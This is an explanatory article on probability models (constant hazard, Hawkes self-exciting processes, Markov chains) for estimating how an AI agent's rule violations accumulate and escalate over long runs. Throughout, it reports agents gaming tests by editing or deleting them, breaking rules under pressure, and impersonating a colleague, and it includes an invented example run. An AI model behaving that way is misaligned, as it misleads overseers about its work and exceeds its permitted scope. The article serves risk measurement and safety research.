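# Self-exciting and Markov-chain models of escalating rule violations by AI agents

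## What a cumulative risk curve measures, and the constant-risk baseline

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as reading files, running commands and calling other software. It sometimes takes hundreds of actions without a person watching, and it may break a rule along the way. Self-exciting processes and Markov chains are two families of probability model for runs in which one broken rule makes further ones more likely. Researchers can use either to estimate cumulative risk, which is the chance that something has gone wrong by the time the agent has taken a given number of actions. That chance depends heavily on what counts as going wrong. Researchers also need to compare it with a baseline in which breaking one rule doesn't change the chance of breaking another.

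### A coding agent and its tests

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a program and forbids it to edit the program's tests, which are short pieces of code that check the program's behaviour. After 30 actions one test still fails, and the agent changes the number the test expects from 2 to 3. A little later it deletes another failing test. By action 80 it has rewritten the whole test file so that every test passes, whatever the program does.

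This run is invented, but real models do behave this way. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models coding tasks whose tests contradicted the written specification, so a model could pass only by cheating, and told them in capitals not to modify the tests. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of these tasks. Some models mostly used subtler tricks, but on another set the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing the tests. Those were 2025 models, and *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) concludes that models increasingly cheat on tests.

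A *step* is one action by the agent, such as a tool call. A *trajectory*, or run, is the full sequence of steps on one task, and run length is the number of steps in it. A *violation* is a step that breaks a rule the agent has received. An edit that breaks a rule could be good work if there were no such rule. For example, in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), 81.5% of the agents' patches edited a test file, and a reviewer might have welcomed many of those edits.

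A *deviation* is any departure from the correct or permitted course, so the term covers honest errors, such as misreading an error message, as well as violations. Evidence about honest errors doesn't necessarily apply to violations, which often aren't oversights. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule, and detected violations with code that inspects the audit logs and the final state of the system. Twelve open models broke rules written in internal documents in 32.2% of runs, and in 43.6% when the software around the agent pressed it to finish. In 98.3% of the violations under pressure, the rule had appeared in a tool's output before the agent first used one of the work tools.

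### Conditional probability, hazard and memory

A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another has happened. Suppose 200 of 1,000 runs contain a violation by step 49, and 8 of the remaining 800 have their first violation at step 50. The chance that a run picked at random has its first violation at step 50 is 8 in 1,000, or 0.8%. The conditional probability, given no violation through step 49, is 8 in 800, or 1%.

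That second figure is a *hazard*, the probability that an event happens at this step given that it has not happened before. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) estimates hazards for agents in episodes of up to 20 steps, where the event is the agent's first decision to claim, which ends the episode.

A process has memory if its past changes the chances of what comes next. Coin tosses have no memory, because the chance of heads is still one half after five heads in a row. Drawing cards without putting them back has memory, because the chance of an ace is 4 in 52 on the first draw, and 3 in 51 on the second if the first card was an ace.

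### The constant-hazard baseline

The simplest model of a run has no memory. At every step the chance of a violation is the same number $h$, whatever came before. One step passes without a violation with probability $1-h$, two steps with probability $(1-h)^2$, and $n$ steps with probability $(1-h)^n$. The probability of at least one violation by step $n$ is what remains:

$$F(n) = 1-(1-h)^n$$

Plotting this against $n$ gives the *first-violation curve*. With $h = 0.01$, it stands at 9.6% after 10 steps, 39.5% after 50 and 63.4% after 100. It first passes 50% at step 69. That step is $\ln(0.5)/\ln(1-h)$, rounded up, so with a hazard ten times smaller the curve passes 50% at step 693. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula for the length of task that a model can finish without an error. They offer it as an illustration and do not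 expect real models to follow it.

The curve flattens as it climbs, even though the hazard stays at 1% per step, because fewer runs are left that could still have a *first* violation. The first ten steps add 9.6 percentage points, while steps 91 to 100 add only 3.9. This flattening is easy to misread as a fall in the agent's risk.

The timing of first violations is weak evidence for much the same reason. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of patients. Among runs that achieved every required outcome, the first breach of a permission came at a median of 42% of the way through, and the rule-breaking runs were about 80 steps long. A constant hazard of 0.01 over 80 steps would put the median at step 33, or 41% of the way. This match probably means little, because the same calculation puts more than 40% of first breaches in the first third of the run, compared with 35% in the benchmark,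 and the benchmark's runs vary in length and difficulty.

The baseline formula still gives a lower bound when the hazard is not constant or memoryless. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, study agents that overlook a safety rule from much earlier in a conversation. They prove that if the hazard is at least $\epsilon$ at every step, after every possible clean history, then the probability of a violation within $n$ steps is at least $1-(1-\epsilon)^n$. The steps need not be independent. Without a fixed minimum, the probability of a violation need not approach 1, even if the hazard never reaches zero. For example, if the hazard is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, the probability of ever seeing a violation never exceeds one half.

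The constant-risk curve also assumes that the run lasts $n$ steps. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) instead treats finishing the job, stopping safely and acting outside the permitted scope as endings that compete at each attempt. If every step carries a 1% chance of a first violation and a separate 1% chance that the agent finishes, the probability of a violation by step 69 is 37.6% instead of 50%, and it never rises above 50%. Many different hazards can produce the same violation rate at a single step limit, so that rate alone does not reveal the hazard. Bouke audited 102 agent-safety evaluations, and none reported everything needed to estimate the full set of competing hazards.

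The other assumption is that every run has the same $h$. Suppose half of all tasks have a hazard of 0.001 and half have 0.05. Across all runs, the hazard is 2.6% at step 1. By step 50 it is 0.5%, not because any individual run became safer but because most runs on the risky tasks have already had their first violation. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a general version of this for curves that plot an agent's success against task length. A curve that seems to show a falling hazard can come from tasks with constant or even rising hazards. In his half-life analysis, Toby Ord first interpreted such data as a constant hazard and later as a declining one, but these curves cannot settle which is right.

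The same mixture can also look like escalation. A run with a violation at step 1 almost certainly belongs to the risky half, so its chance of another at step 2 is 4.9%, against 2.5% for a run that started clean, even though the risk has not risen in either run. Differences of this kind occur in practice. In *BABA-Bench*, 68% of the model-scenario pairs that produced any permission breach produced one in two or more repeat runs.

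### What escalation changes

Escalation breaks the baseline's assumption that the past of the run is irrelevant. In the baseline, an agent that has just committed its first violation has the same chance $h$ of committing another at the next step. In an escalating run, the hazard of the next violation depends on what has already happened. For example, the coding agent might have a 1% chance per step of altering a test before it has altered any, and a 5% chance per step afterwards.

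A hazard can rise with the step number without any escalation. An agent may become less reliable at step 200 because its instructions are far back in a long transcript, even if it has broken no rules so far. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) distinguish the average hazard among runs that have survived to a given step from the hazard of a single run given its history. Escalation is a claim about the hazard of the single run.

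The first-violation curve uses only the hazards of runs that have not yet had a violation, because a run leaves the calculation at its first violation. What happens later in that run does not affect the curve.

### Four quantities that "risk" can mean

"The risk by step 100" could refer to any of these:

- the probability of at least one violation by step 100
- the expected number of violations by step 100, meaning the average count over many runs
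- the probability that the run is in a deviant condition *at* step 100, for example with the test file still altered
- the probability of *irreversible failure* by step 100, an outcome that nobody can undo, such as a leaked file

Two hypothetical coding agents each have a 1% chance per step of breaking a rule until their first violation. The steady agent's chance stays at 1% after that, and any forbidden edit it makes is undone one step later. The escalating agent's chance rises to 5% per step, and it never restores the file. For both agents, one violation in 50 destroys something that has no backup, and the agent keeps working afterwards.

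| At step 100 | Steady agent | Escalating agent |
|---|---|---|
| At least one violation | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| Expected number of violations | 1.00 | 2.46 |
| In a deviant condition | 1.0% | 63.4% |
| Irreversible failure | 2.0% | 4.7% |

An escalating run takes on average $(1-0.99^{100})/0.01 = 63.4$ steps up to and including its first violation, or to the end if there is none. That leaves 36.6 steps at the higher rate, so the expected number of violations is $63.4 \times 0.01 + 36.6 \times 0.05 = 2.46$. Dividing by 50 gives 4.9% for irreversible failure, which is slightly too high because some runs would have two irreversible failures and the table counts each run once.

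The agent in the original example also made larger edits as it went on. If one in 10 later violations is destructive, instead of one in 50, the probability of irreversible failure rises to 16.4%, but the probability of at least one violation is still 63.4%. An evaluation that records only whether each run included a violation would therefore rate all of these agents as equally risky.

Shen and colleagues count a run as a violation if it has crossed a safety boundary, even if the agent repairs the damage. This makes sense for a rule against deleting email without approval, but for other rules, how long the deviation lasts matters more. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to get information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It gave its own chat account that name, sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer,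 without ever restoring the account name. A measure of time spent in violation would cover most of this run, but a count of violations would barely reflect it.

The same four quantities appear in medical statistics as first hospital admission, number of admissions, being in hospital on a given day, and death. *The Challenge of Time-to-Event Analysis for Multiple Events* (Schmeller, Erdmann and colleagues, 2026) analyses a heart-failure trial in which 1,022 patients had 3,016 readmissions, up to 27 for one person. Stopping at each patient's first readmission would have discarded most of the readmissions. It would also have missed that each earlier admission was associated with a 24% higher hazard of the next. Part of that association may arise because sicker patients are admitted more often, just as riskier tasks can lead to more repeat violations among agents.

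### Two ways to give a run a memory

In a self-exciting process, of which the Hawkes process is the standard example, each violation itself raises the rate of further violations above its baseline, and this increase fades as the run continues. The coding agent's forbidden edit, for example, might make a similar edit more likely because it stays in the transcript that the language model reads before every action. A second edit would add a second increase. The total increase depends on how many violations there have been and how recent they are, so the statistical model doesn't need a separate variable for the agent's condition.

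In a Markov chain, a change in the condition of the agent or its surroundings raises the risk. At each step the run is in one of a few states, such as compliant, deviant, recovered or irreversibly failed, and the chances for the next step depend only on the current state. Irreversible failure is an absorbing state, which the run never leaves once it enters. The move from compliant to deviant could begin with a misread instruction or outside pressure instead of a violation. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), coding agents tended to violate their standing instructions more over time when their environment pushed them towards a competing value such as security. Violations in such a run can cluster without any of them causing the next. If the agent returns to the compliant state, its risk drops back at once, even if it has already broken the rule ten times.

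## Self-exciting processes: each violation raises the rate of later ones

Alan Hawkes introduced the standard self-exciting process in 1971. Seismologists were the first to use it, because earthquakes trigger aftershocks, and researchers have since used it to model stock-market trades, gang violence and neuron firing. *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* (Laub, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reviews some fifty years of this work.

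### The rate after a violation

A Hawkes process describes events by their rate, the expected number per unit of time at a given moment. For an agent the natural unit is one step. If violations have happened at times $t_1, t_2, \ldots$, the rate at a later time $t$ is

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t_i < t} \alpha\, e^{-\beta (t - t_i)}$$

The baseline rate $\mu$ applies when no earlier violation still has an effect. Each violation raises the rate by $\alpha$, and this increase fades at a speed set by the decay $\beta$.

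In this example, $\mu = 0.03$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.2$. A rate of 0.03 gives a 2.96% chance of a violation in one step, since rate and probability are nearly equal when both are small. If the coding agent from the earlier example makes its first forbidden edit at step 20, its rate jumps from 0.03 to 0.13. The increase halves about every 3.5 steps, so the rate falls to 0.067 by step 25. If the agent edits another test at that point, the rate jumps to 0.167, because the increases add up. After five more steps without a violation, the rate falls to 0.08.

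Modelers use exponential decay mostly for convenience. It lets them simulate or forecast the process from its current rate, without the list of earlier events. *An Introduction to Applied Probability and Stochastic Processes* (2026) explains that Hawkes processes in general lack this property. Seismologists often prefer a slower decay because the aftershocks of a large earthquake can continue for ten years or more. There is no obvious reason to expect exponential decay for agents, and the effect of a violation that stays in the transcript might not fade at all.

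The jump could also differ between violations. Deleting a test file may raise the rate of later violations more than changing one number in it, just as large earthquakes trigger more aftershocks than small ones. *Hawkes Processes with Stochastic Excitations* (Lee, Lim and Ong, 2016) lets the jump size vary randomly over time. If the jump sizes don't depend on the past, the averages below still hold with the mean jump in place of $\alpha$.

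### Families of violations

There is a second way to build exactly the same process, which Hawkes and David Oakes published in 1974. Spontaneous violations arrive at the constant rate $\mu$. Every violation, spontaneous or not, then produces offspring of its own, at a rate of $\alpha e^{-\beta s}$ when $s$ steps have passed. The average number of direct offspring is the area under that curve, the *branching ratio*:

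$$\eta = \int_0^\infty \alpha\, e^{-\beta s}\, ds = \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Here each violation directly triggers 0.5 later violations on average. The number follows a Poisson distribution, so 61% of violations ($e^{-0.5}$) trigger none.

A spontaneous violation has on average $\eta$ children, $\eta^2$ grandchildren and so on. If $\eta$ is below 1, the mean size of the whole family, including the violation that started it, is

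$$1 + \eta + \eta^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-\eta}$$

Each spontaneous violation starts a cluster that averages $1/(1-\eta)$ violations, counting the first. That is 2 for a branching ratio $\eta$ of 0.5, and 10 for 0.9. The long-run overall rate is therefore $\mu/(1-\eta)$, or 0.06 in the example. The branching ratio is also the long-run share of violations triggered by earlier ones, which is half in the example.

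The log of a run does not show which earlier violation, if any, was the parent of a later one. It only lets us calculate the probability that a violation was spontaneous, which is the baseline's share of the rate at that moment. The coding agent's second edit came when the rate was 0.067, of which 0.03 was baseline, so it had a 45% chance of being spontaneous. An estimate such as "half of the violations were triggered" therefore depends on the fitted baseline, and it will be wrong if the baseline is wrong, for example because it leaves out a difficult stretch of the task.

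### The first violation

How does excitation change the chance that a run has any violation at all? It doesn't. To see why, cut a run of length $T$ into tiny intervals of length $\delta$. As long as nothing has happened, the sum in the formula for the rate is empty and the rate is exactly $\mu$. Each interval then passes cleanly with probability $1-\mu\delta$, and all $T/\delta$ of them do so with probability $(1-\mu\delta)^{T/\delta}$. As $\delta$ shrinks, this becomes

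$$P(\text{no violation by } T) = e^{-\mu T}$$

The probability that a run is still clean does not depend on $\alpha$ or $\beta$. With $\mu = 0.03$, 5.0% of runs are still clean at step 100, whether the jump is 0, 0.1 or 10. This is the constant-hazard curve again, with $h = 1-e^{-\mu}$. An evaluation that stops every run at its first violation can estimate $\mu$ well, but its data contain no information about $\alpha$.

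The result depends on a condition that is easy to overlook, namely that the run starts with no violation already in its context. Zhu (2013), in *Nonlinear Hawkes Processes*, states it as an explicit assumption that the process has an empty past. An agent may instead resume an old session, or take over a transcript from another agent that has already broken a rule. *Hawkes process and Edgeworth expansion with application to maximum likelihood estimator* (2020) defines a process for this case, in which the rate starts at $\mu + x$ and the excess $x$ decays. The probability of no violation is always $e$ to the minus the accumulated rate, so it becomes

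$$P(\text{no violation by } T) = \exp\left(-\mu T - \frac{x}{\beta}\left(1-e^{-\beta T}\right)\right)$$

If one violation happened just before the run began, $x = \alpha = 0.1$, and the chance of a violation in the first ten steps is 52%, compared with 26% with no prior violation. By step 100 the chances are nearly equal, at 97.0% and 95.0%. A test for this effect should therefore use the early steps.

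Honest errors can also invalidate the result. If misreading an error message makes the agent more likely to break a rule, its violation rate is already above $\mu$ before the first violation.

Unseen earlier events are a familiar problem in medical data. *A new method for augmenting short time series* (2026), which models pain crises in sickle cell disease, describes observation from the onset as a common assumption of Hawkes models. Potter, Everett and colleagues (2025) tested how this assumption affects the estimates in *Temporal Point Process Modeling of Aggressive Behavior Onset*. They studied aggressive episodes among autistic young people in psychiatric hospitals, in observation sessions that began at an arbitrary point during a patient's stay. Letting the rate start above or below the baseline lowered the estimated baseline by about a quarter, but changed the branching ratio only from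 0.896 to 0.868. Fitting a Hawkes process to agent logs that begin mid-run should produce the same sort of error in $\mu$.

### The expected number of violations

Excitation does change how many violations follow the first. Let $m(t)$ be the rate at time $t$ averaged over many runs. Two things move it. The part above the baseline fades at speed $\beta$, and new violations, which happen at rate $m$, each add $\alpha$. *The Malliavin-Stein method for Hawkes functionals* (2021) derives the resulting equation:

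$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \beta(\mu - m) + \alpha m$$

A run with a clean start has $m(0) = \mu$, and the solution is

$$m(t) = \frac{\mu}{\beta-\alpha}\left(\beta - \alpha\, e^{-(\beta-\alpha)t}\right)$$

Adding up the rate from 0 to $T$ gives the expected number of violations:

$$E[N(T)] = \frac{\beta\mu T}{\beta-\alpha} - \frac{\alpha\mu}{(\beta-\alpha)^2}\left(1-e^{-(\beta-\alpha)T}\right)$$

In the example, the first term is 6 and the second is 0.3, so the expected count by step 100 is 5.7. Without excitation, the expected count would be $\mu T = 3$.

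Counting violations by family gives the same answer. A run has on average 3 spontaneous violations by step 100, and each starts a family with a mean size of 2, for a total of 6. On average, 0.3 of these are descendants that would occur after the run ended, which leaves 5.7.

The equation holds only for exponential decay. For other decay shapes, *Expecting to be HIP* (2016) derives an integral equation for the mean rate. *An Elementary Derivation of Moments of Hawkes Processes* (Cui, Hawkes and Yi, 2019) gives a step-by-step method that also yields the variance and higher moments.

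Violations come in bursts, so their counts vary widely. In the middle of a very long run with these parameters, a stretch of 100 steps contains 6 violations on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7 by the formula in Laub and colleagues' review. A memoryless process with the same average would have a standard deviation of 2.4. An unusually wide spread in counts therefore suggests excitation, although differences in difficulty between runs would also produce one.

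### Below, at and above a branching ratio of one

If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the formula for the expected count divides by zero, but solving the differential equation directly gives a mean rate that rises linearly, $m(t) = \mu(1+\beta t)$, and an expected count of $\mu T + \mu\beta T^2/2$. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.2$, the expected count is 33 by step 100. If $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, the exponent in the formula is positive and the mean rate grows exponentially.

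The table keeps $\mu = 0.03$ and $\beta = 0.2$ and changes only the jump.

| By step | At least one violation (any $\alpha$) | Expected count, $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 0.1$ ($\eta = 0.5$) | $\alpha = 0.2$ ($\eta = 1$) | $\alpha = 0.25$ ($\eta = 1.25$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 77.7% | 1.5 | 2.7 | 9.0 | 27.5 |
| 100 | 95.0% | 3.0 | 5.7 | 33 | 430 |

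The last two columns would be hard to tell apart in practice over ten steps, but by step 100 one is 13 times the other. A small error in an estimate of $\eta$ from short runs can therefore lead to a very bad forecast for long ones.

Below a branching ratio of 1, every family dies out and the mean rate levels off. At exactly 1, every family still dies out, but the mean family size is infinite because a few families become enormous. Above 1, some families never die out. With $\eta = 1.25$, 63% of spontaneous violations start a family that dies out, and the other 37% start one that would keep growing for as long as the run lasted. The mean of 430 averages over runs where such a growing family starts early, starts late or never starts, so it does not describe a typical run.

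That number is also impossible, since a run of 100 steps cannot contain more than 100 violations. The mean rate passes one violation per step at around step 40 and reaches 22 per step by step 100. The model treats time as continuous, so it allows dozens of events between one step and the next.

Zhu also describes a worse case, in which the rate grows faster than in proportion to the accumulated excitation. Such a process can explode, producing infinitely many events in a finite time. In one of Zhu's simulations this seems to happen at around time 6. A model fitted to event counts with an exponential rate function, a standard choice in count regression, can also explode when simulated forward.

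Fitted branching ratios can be close to 1. Potter and colleagues estimated 0.897, with values between 0.85 and 0.95, from 6,665 episodes among 70 patients. That range corresponds to mean family sizes of 7 to 20. The estimate is probably too high because the model used the same parameters for every patient, even though one patient accounted for 26.5% of the episode onsets. Differences between patients can look like excitation, as can differences between tasks. Potter and colleagues propose a model with separate parameters for each patient as a next step.

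### Working in steps

Agents act in discrete steps, so it makes sense to model the probability $p_n$ of a violation at step $n$ directly. Let $X_k$ be 1 if step $k$ was a violation and 0 if it wasn't. The linear version is

$$p_n = \mu + \alpha \sum_{k<n} X_k\,(1-\beta)^{\,n-k-1}$$

Now $\beta$ is the fraction of the increase that disappears at each step. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, one violation adds 0.1 to the next step's probability, 0.08 to the one after that, then 0.064 and so on. These increases add up to 0.5, so the branching ratio is still $\alpha/\beta$. The expected count by step 100 is again 5.7, and the chance of at least one violation is $1-0.97^{100} = 95.2\%$.

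A probability can't exceed 1, so a per-step model may need a ceiling. *Convergence of the Discrete-Time Compound Hawkes Process with Exponential or Erlang Kernel* (2021) uses the simplest kind, which makes an event certain once the formula reaches 1. Even if the agent has broken a rule at every step so far, the formula for $p_n$ cannot exceed $\mu + \eta$, where $\eta$ is the branching ratio. That limit is 0.53 in the example, so no ceiling is necessary. With $\eta = 1.25$ the formula can reach 1.28, so the model needs one.

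In that second case, once $p_n$ reaches the ceiling of 1, the next step is certain to be a violation. That violation keeps the probability at 1, so the run breaks a rule at every step from then on. Real agents might get stuck in this way, but the model predicts it regardless, because it cuts off a straight line at 1.

A logistic link avoids the cutoff. It adds up the excitation on the scale of log-odds and converts the total into a probability:

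$$p_n = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a + b S_n)}}, \qquad S_n = \sum_{k<n} X_k\,(1-\beta)^{\,n-k-1}$$

The result always lies between 0 and 1. This is ordinary logistic regression with a fading count of past violations as a predictor, so it is easy to fit. A researcher can also add the step number or task difficulty as predictors. The model belongs to the nonlinear Hawkes processes that Zhu studies, in which the rate can be any increasing function of the accumulated excitation. If $b$ is negative, a violation lowers the risk.

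The choice of link matters more than it may seem. Set $a = -3.476$ and $b = 1.575$ with $\beta = 0.2$, and the logistic model matches the linear one at the baseline (3%) and immediately after a single violation (13%). It then departs quickly:

| Violations in a row, just before this step | Linear | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% |
| 1 | 13% | 13% |
| 2 | 21% | 35% |
| 3 | 27% | 59% |
| A very long series | 53% | 99% |

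In the logistic model, each violation multiplies the odds by 4.8, so its effect depends on how high the risk already is, and no single number corresponds to $\eta$. If we ignore random fluctuations, a run with these parameters can settle into breaking rules at either about 4% or about 99% of steps, with a tipping point near 38%. It behaves rather like a two-state Markov chain, although the model does not specify two states. We could not tell which link function is right from data on runs with only one or two violations.

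### Excitation that never fades, and violations that lower the risk

If $\beta$ is zero, every violation raises the rate permanently, and the rate is $\mu + \alpha N(t)$, where $N(t)$ is the number of violations so far. The Yule process, a classic model of how species multiply, grows in the same way, since every existing species can give rise to new ones. The expected count is

$$E[N(T)] = \frac{\mu}{\alpha}\left(e^{\alpha T}-1\right)$$

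With $\mu = 0.03$, a permanent jump of 0.01 leads to 5.2 violations by step 100, nearly as many as the fading jump of 0.1 produced. A jump of 0.02 leads to 9.6, and one of 0.05 to 88. Any positive jump makes this process unstable in an unlimited run, because each violation keeps triggering others indefinitely. In a run of fixed length, how much this matters depends on the product $\alpha T$. The first-violation curve is the same as before.

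Pólya's urn is another model in which the effect of past steps never fades. The urn starts with 3 red balls and 97 black ones. Each step draws a ball at random, counts a violation if it is red, and returns it with ten more of the same colour. A violation at step 1 raises the chance of one at step 2 from 3% to 11.8%, while a clean first step lowers it to 2.7%. Averaged over all runs, the chance at every step is still 3%, so the expected count by step 100 is 3, the same as without memory. But only about 52% of runs have any violation by then, instead of 95%. The first-violation curve changes because clean steps lower the risk, which they never do in a Hawkes process with a clean start.

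The urn model gives every possible sequence of clean steps and violations exactly the same probability as a model in which each run draws a hazard from a suitable beta distribution at the start and keeps it to the end. In the urn model, each violation makes later ones more likely, whereas in the fixed-hazard model the agent never changes and some runs are simply riskier than others. Researchers cannot tell the two models apart from logs of separate runs, however many they have. They need repeated runs with the same underlying risk, or an experiment that deliberately inserts a violation.

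A violation might also make the next one *less* likely. For example, a forbidden command may return a warning that reminds the agent of the rule. Such processes are called self-correcting, or self-inhibiting. Laub and colleagues obtain one by making $\alpha$ negative and replacing any negative rate with zero. With $\alpha = -0.1$, the rate drops to zero after a single violation, stays there for six steps and then climbs back towards 0.03. By step 100, the expected count is below 3, but 95.0% of runs still have at least one violation. The violations are more evenly spaced than they would be by chance. In other self-correcting models, the risk also builds up while no violation occurs, as strain builds up along a geological fault, so the hazard of the first violation rises over time.

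A model that allows only positive jumps in the rate can't detect self-correction, where a violation lowers the rate of later ones. Potter and colleagues restricted the jump in this way, which was reasonable for clustered outbursts but would be a mistake for agents that receive warnings.

### Several agents

When agents work together, a violation by one may lead another to break a rule, perhaps because the second agent reads the first one's messages or copies its code. The single branching ratio then becomes a matrix with one entry for each pair of agents. Each entry is the average number of violations by one agent that a violation by the other directly triggers. The diagonal entries measure each agent's effect on itself.

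The matrix's largest eigenvalue, also called its spectral radius, replaces $\eta$. It is the factor by which the number of violations is multiplied from one generation to the next, once each agent's share of them has stabilized. Suppose each of two agents has a branching ratio of 0.5 alone, and each violation by one triggers on average 0.3 violations by the other. The largest eigenvalue is $0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8$. With a baseline of 0.03, each agent's long-run rate is $0.03/(1-0.8) = 0.15$, compared with 0.06 alone. If the cross-effect is 0.6, the eigenvalue is 1.1 and the pair is unstable, although either agent would be stable alone.

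Runaway growth here requires a loop in which each agent affects the other. If the first agent affects the second by 0.6 but the second does not affect the first, the largest eigenvalue stays at 0.5, and the second agent's rate rises only to 0.132.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) apply this to fleets of AI agents in finance, where one compromised agent might raise the risk at others. Nagaraj and Lee, who both work in the Federal Reserve System, prove that the rates stay finite only if the largest eigenvalue is below 1. They also show that splitting a uniform fleet into $m$ isolated groups divides the eigenvalue by $m$, so splitting a fleet in two would lower its eigenvalue from 1.5 to 0.75. But this assumes the influence between groups disappears. If agents cut off from the other half communicate twice as much within their own, the eigenvalue stays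 at 1.5. The paper's numbers are illustrative, and fitting the matrix to real systems remains an open problem.

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reaches the same threshold using epidemiology. It models agent sessions, each of which can pass harmful material to later sessions until it corrects itself or someone resets or quarantines it. Below the threshold, the expected cascade size is finite, while above it a very large cascade is possible but not certain. *HawkesLLM* (2026) fits a Hawkes process with several components to language-model agents, but it models when they are active in a text simulation, not whether they break rules.

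### Violent incidents in a forensic hospital

One of the closest precedents for a step-by-step model of rule-breaking is a study of violence in a forensic hospital, a secure psychiatric hospital whose patients mostly arrive through the criminal justice system. *Estimation of Multivariate Discrete Hawkes Processes* (Brisley, Ross and colleagues, 2023) analyzes violent incidents on the hospital's 12 wards from June 2012 to the start of 2019. Staff recorded the times by hand, usually to the nearest five minutes, and about 11% of incidents shared a five-minute slot with another. The continuous Hawkes process doesn't allow simultaneous events, so the paper treats each slot as one step.

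Their model is the linear one above, except that a slot can contain more than one incident and the baseline varies with the hour of the day, because incidents are rarer at night.

When an incident could raise the rate of later ones only in its own ward, the model attributed 13% of incidents to earlier incidents and 87% to the baseline. That is about 1.15 incidents in total for every spontaneous one, far from the critical value. In the final version of the model, an incident's effect lasted 1.7 days on average, or roughly 490 steps.

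Brisley and colleagues then compared several versions of the model by their log-likelihood on the last 15% of the data. Log-likelihood measures how probable a model made the incidents that happened, and values closer to zero are better. A version with no excitation scored −4,946.9. Letting incidents raise the rate of later ones in the same ward improved the score to −4,742.0, with a gain on all 12 wards. Letting them also raise the rate in other wards only improved it to −4,740.1. In that version, 79% of the excitation stayed within the same ward and the rest crossed between wards.

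Staff also sound an alarm after especially violent incidents, and patients can hear it throughout the hospital. Including the alarm in the model improved the score slightly again, to −4,736.4. The alarm's extra effect accounted for only 2% of incidents, but three quarters of that effect was on other wards. Under the model, the alarm had about a 75% probability of having caused one burst of incidents.

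So a modest amount of excitation can noticeably improve predictions, even when most incidents are spontaneous. It is less clear whether the excitation is causal. The model's baseline rate changes with the time of day but not from week to week, so if a volatile patient spends a month on a ward, or the ward is short of staff for a few days, incidents will cluster without triggering one another and the model will count some of them as triggered. The same problem arises when an agent reaches a difficult part of its task. Unlike the hospital, researchers who study agents can test for causation by running the same task from the same point with and without a violation in the transcript.

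## Markov chains with compliant, deviant and irreversible states

In a Markov chain, the current risk depends only on the state the run is in now, whereas in a self-exciting process it depends on when every earlier violation happened. Weber (2011) writes in *Markov Chains* that a Markov process "has no memory of how the present state was reached". Andrei Markov introduced these chains in 1906.

### Two states

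Take the coding agent again. Its run is compliant while the test file is as the company left it, and deviant while the file contains a forbidden edit. At each step a compliant run becomes deviant with the entry probability $q$, and a deviant run becomes compliant again with the recovery probability $r$, for example because the agent restores the file. The transition matrix lists these chances, with a row for the current state and a column for the next one:

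$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 1-q & q \\ r & 1-r \end{pmatrix}$$

The top row is for a compliant run and the bottom row for a deviant one. Each row adds up to 1 because the run must be in one of the states at the next step.

The Markov property is the assumption that these numbers are all we need. If $X_n$ is the state after $n$ steps, then

$$P(X_{n+1} \mid X_n, X_{n-1}, \ldots, X_0) = P(X_{n+1} \mid X_n)$$

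The Markov property is a strong assumption. It implies that a run that has returned to compliance is exactly as likely to deviate at the next step as one that has never deviated, and that a run that has been deviant for 80 steps is exactly as likely to recover at the next step as one that has just become deviant.

The steps are still not independent. With $q = 0.03$ and $r = 0.12$, a deviant run has an 88% chance of being deviant at the next step, compared with 3% for a compliant run. Deviant steps therefore come in long stretches.

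### Deviant now, or deviant at some point

Let $d_n$ be the probability that a run is deviant after $n$ steps. There are two ways to be deviant after the next one. Either the run was compliant and deviated, or it was deviant already and did not recover:

$$d_{n+1} = q(1-d_n) + (1-r)d_n = q + (1-q-r)\,d_n$$

The probability stops changing when $d_{n+1} = d_n$, which happens at $q/(q+r)$. Subtracting that value from both sides shows that the distance to it shrinks by the same factor, $1-q-r$, at every step. A run that starts compliant has $d_0 = 0$, so

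$$d_n = \frac{q}{q+r}\left[1-(1-q-r)^n\right]$$

With $q = 0.03$ and $r = 0.12$, the plateau is $0.03/0.15 = 20\%$. The same figure follows from the stretch lengths, since a compliant stretch lasts $1/q = 33.3$ steps on average and a deviant one $1/r = 8.3$, which makes the run deviant for 8.3 of every 41.7 steps.

The plateau depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. The lecture notes *Discrete time Markov chains* describe a virus that switches between two strains with equal probability in each direction. In the long run it spends half its time in each strain, however rarely it mutates. If the agent's $q$ and $r$ were both ten times smaller, the plateau would still be 20%, but the run would take about ten times as long to approach it.

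The chance that the run has deviated *at some point* is much simpler. Before its first deviation a run has always been compliant, so it passes each step with probability $1-q$. The chance of at least one deviation by step $n$ is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

The formula doesn't include $r$ because a run can only recover after it has deviated. If every deviation starts with a violation, it is the same as the first-violation curve from the constant-hazard baseline, with $h = q$.

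| After step | Deviant now | Deviant at some point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 11.1% | 14.1% |
| 10 | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| 20 | 19.2% | 45.6% |
| 50 | 20.0% | 78.2% |
| 100 | 20.0% | 95.2% |

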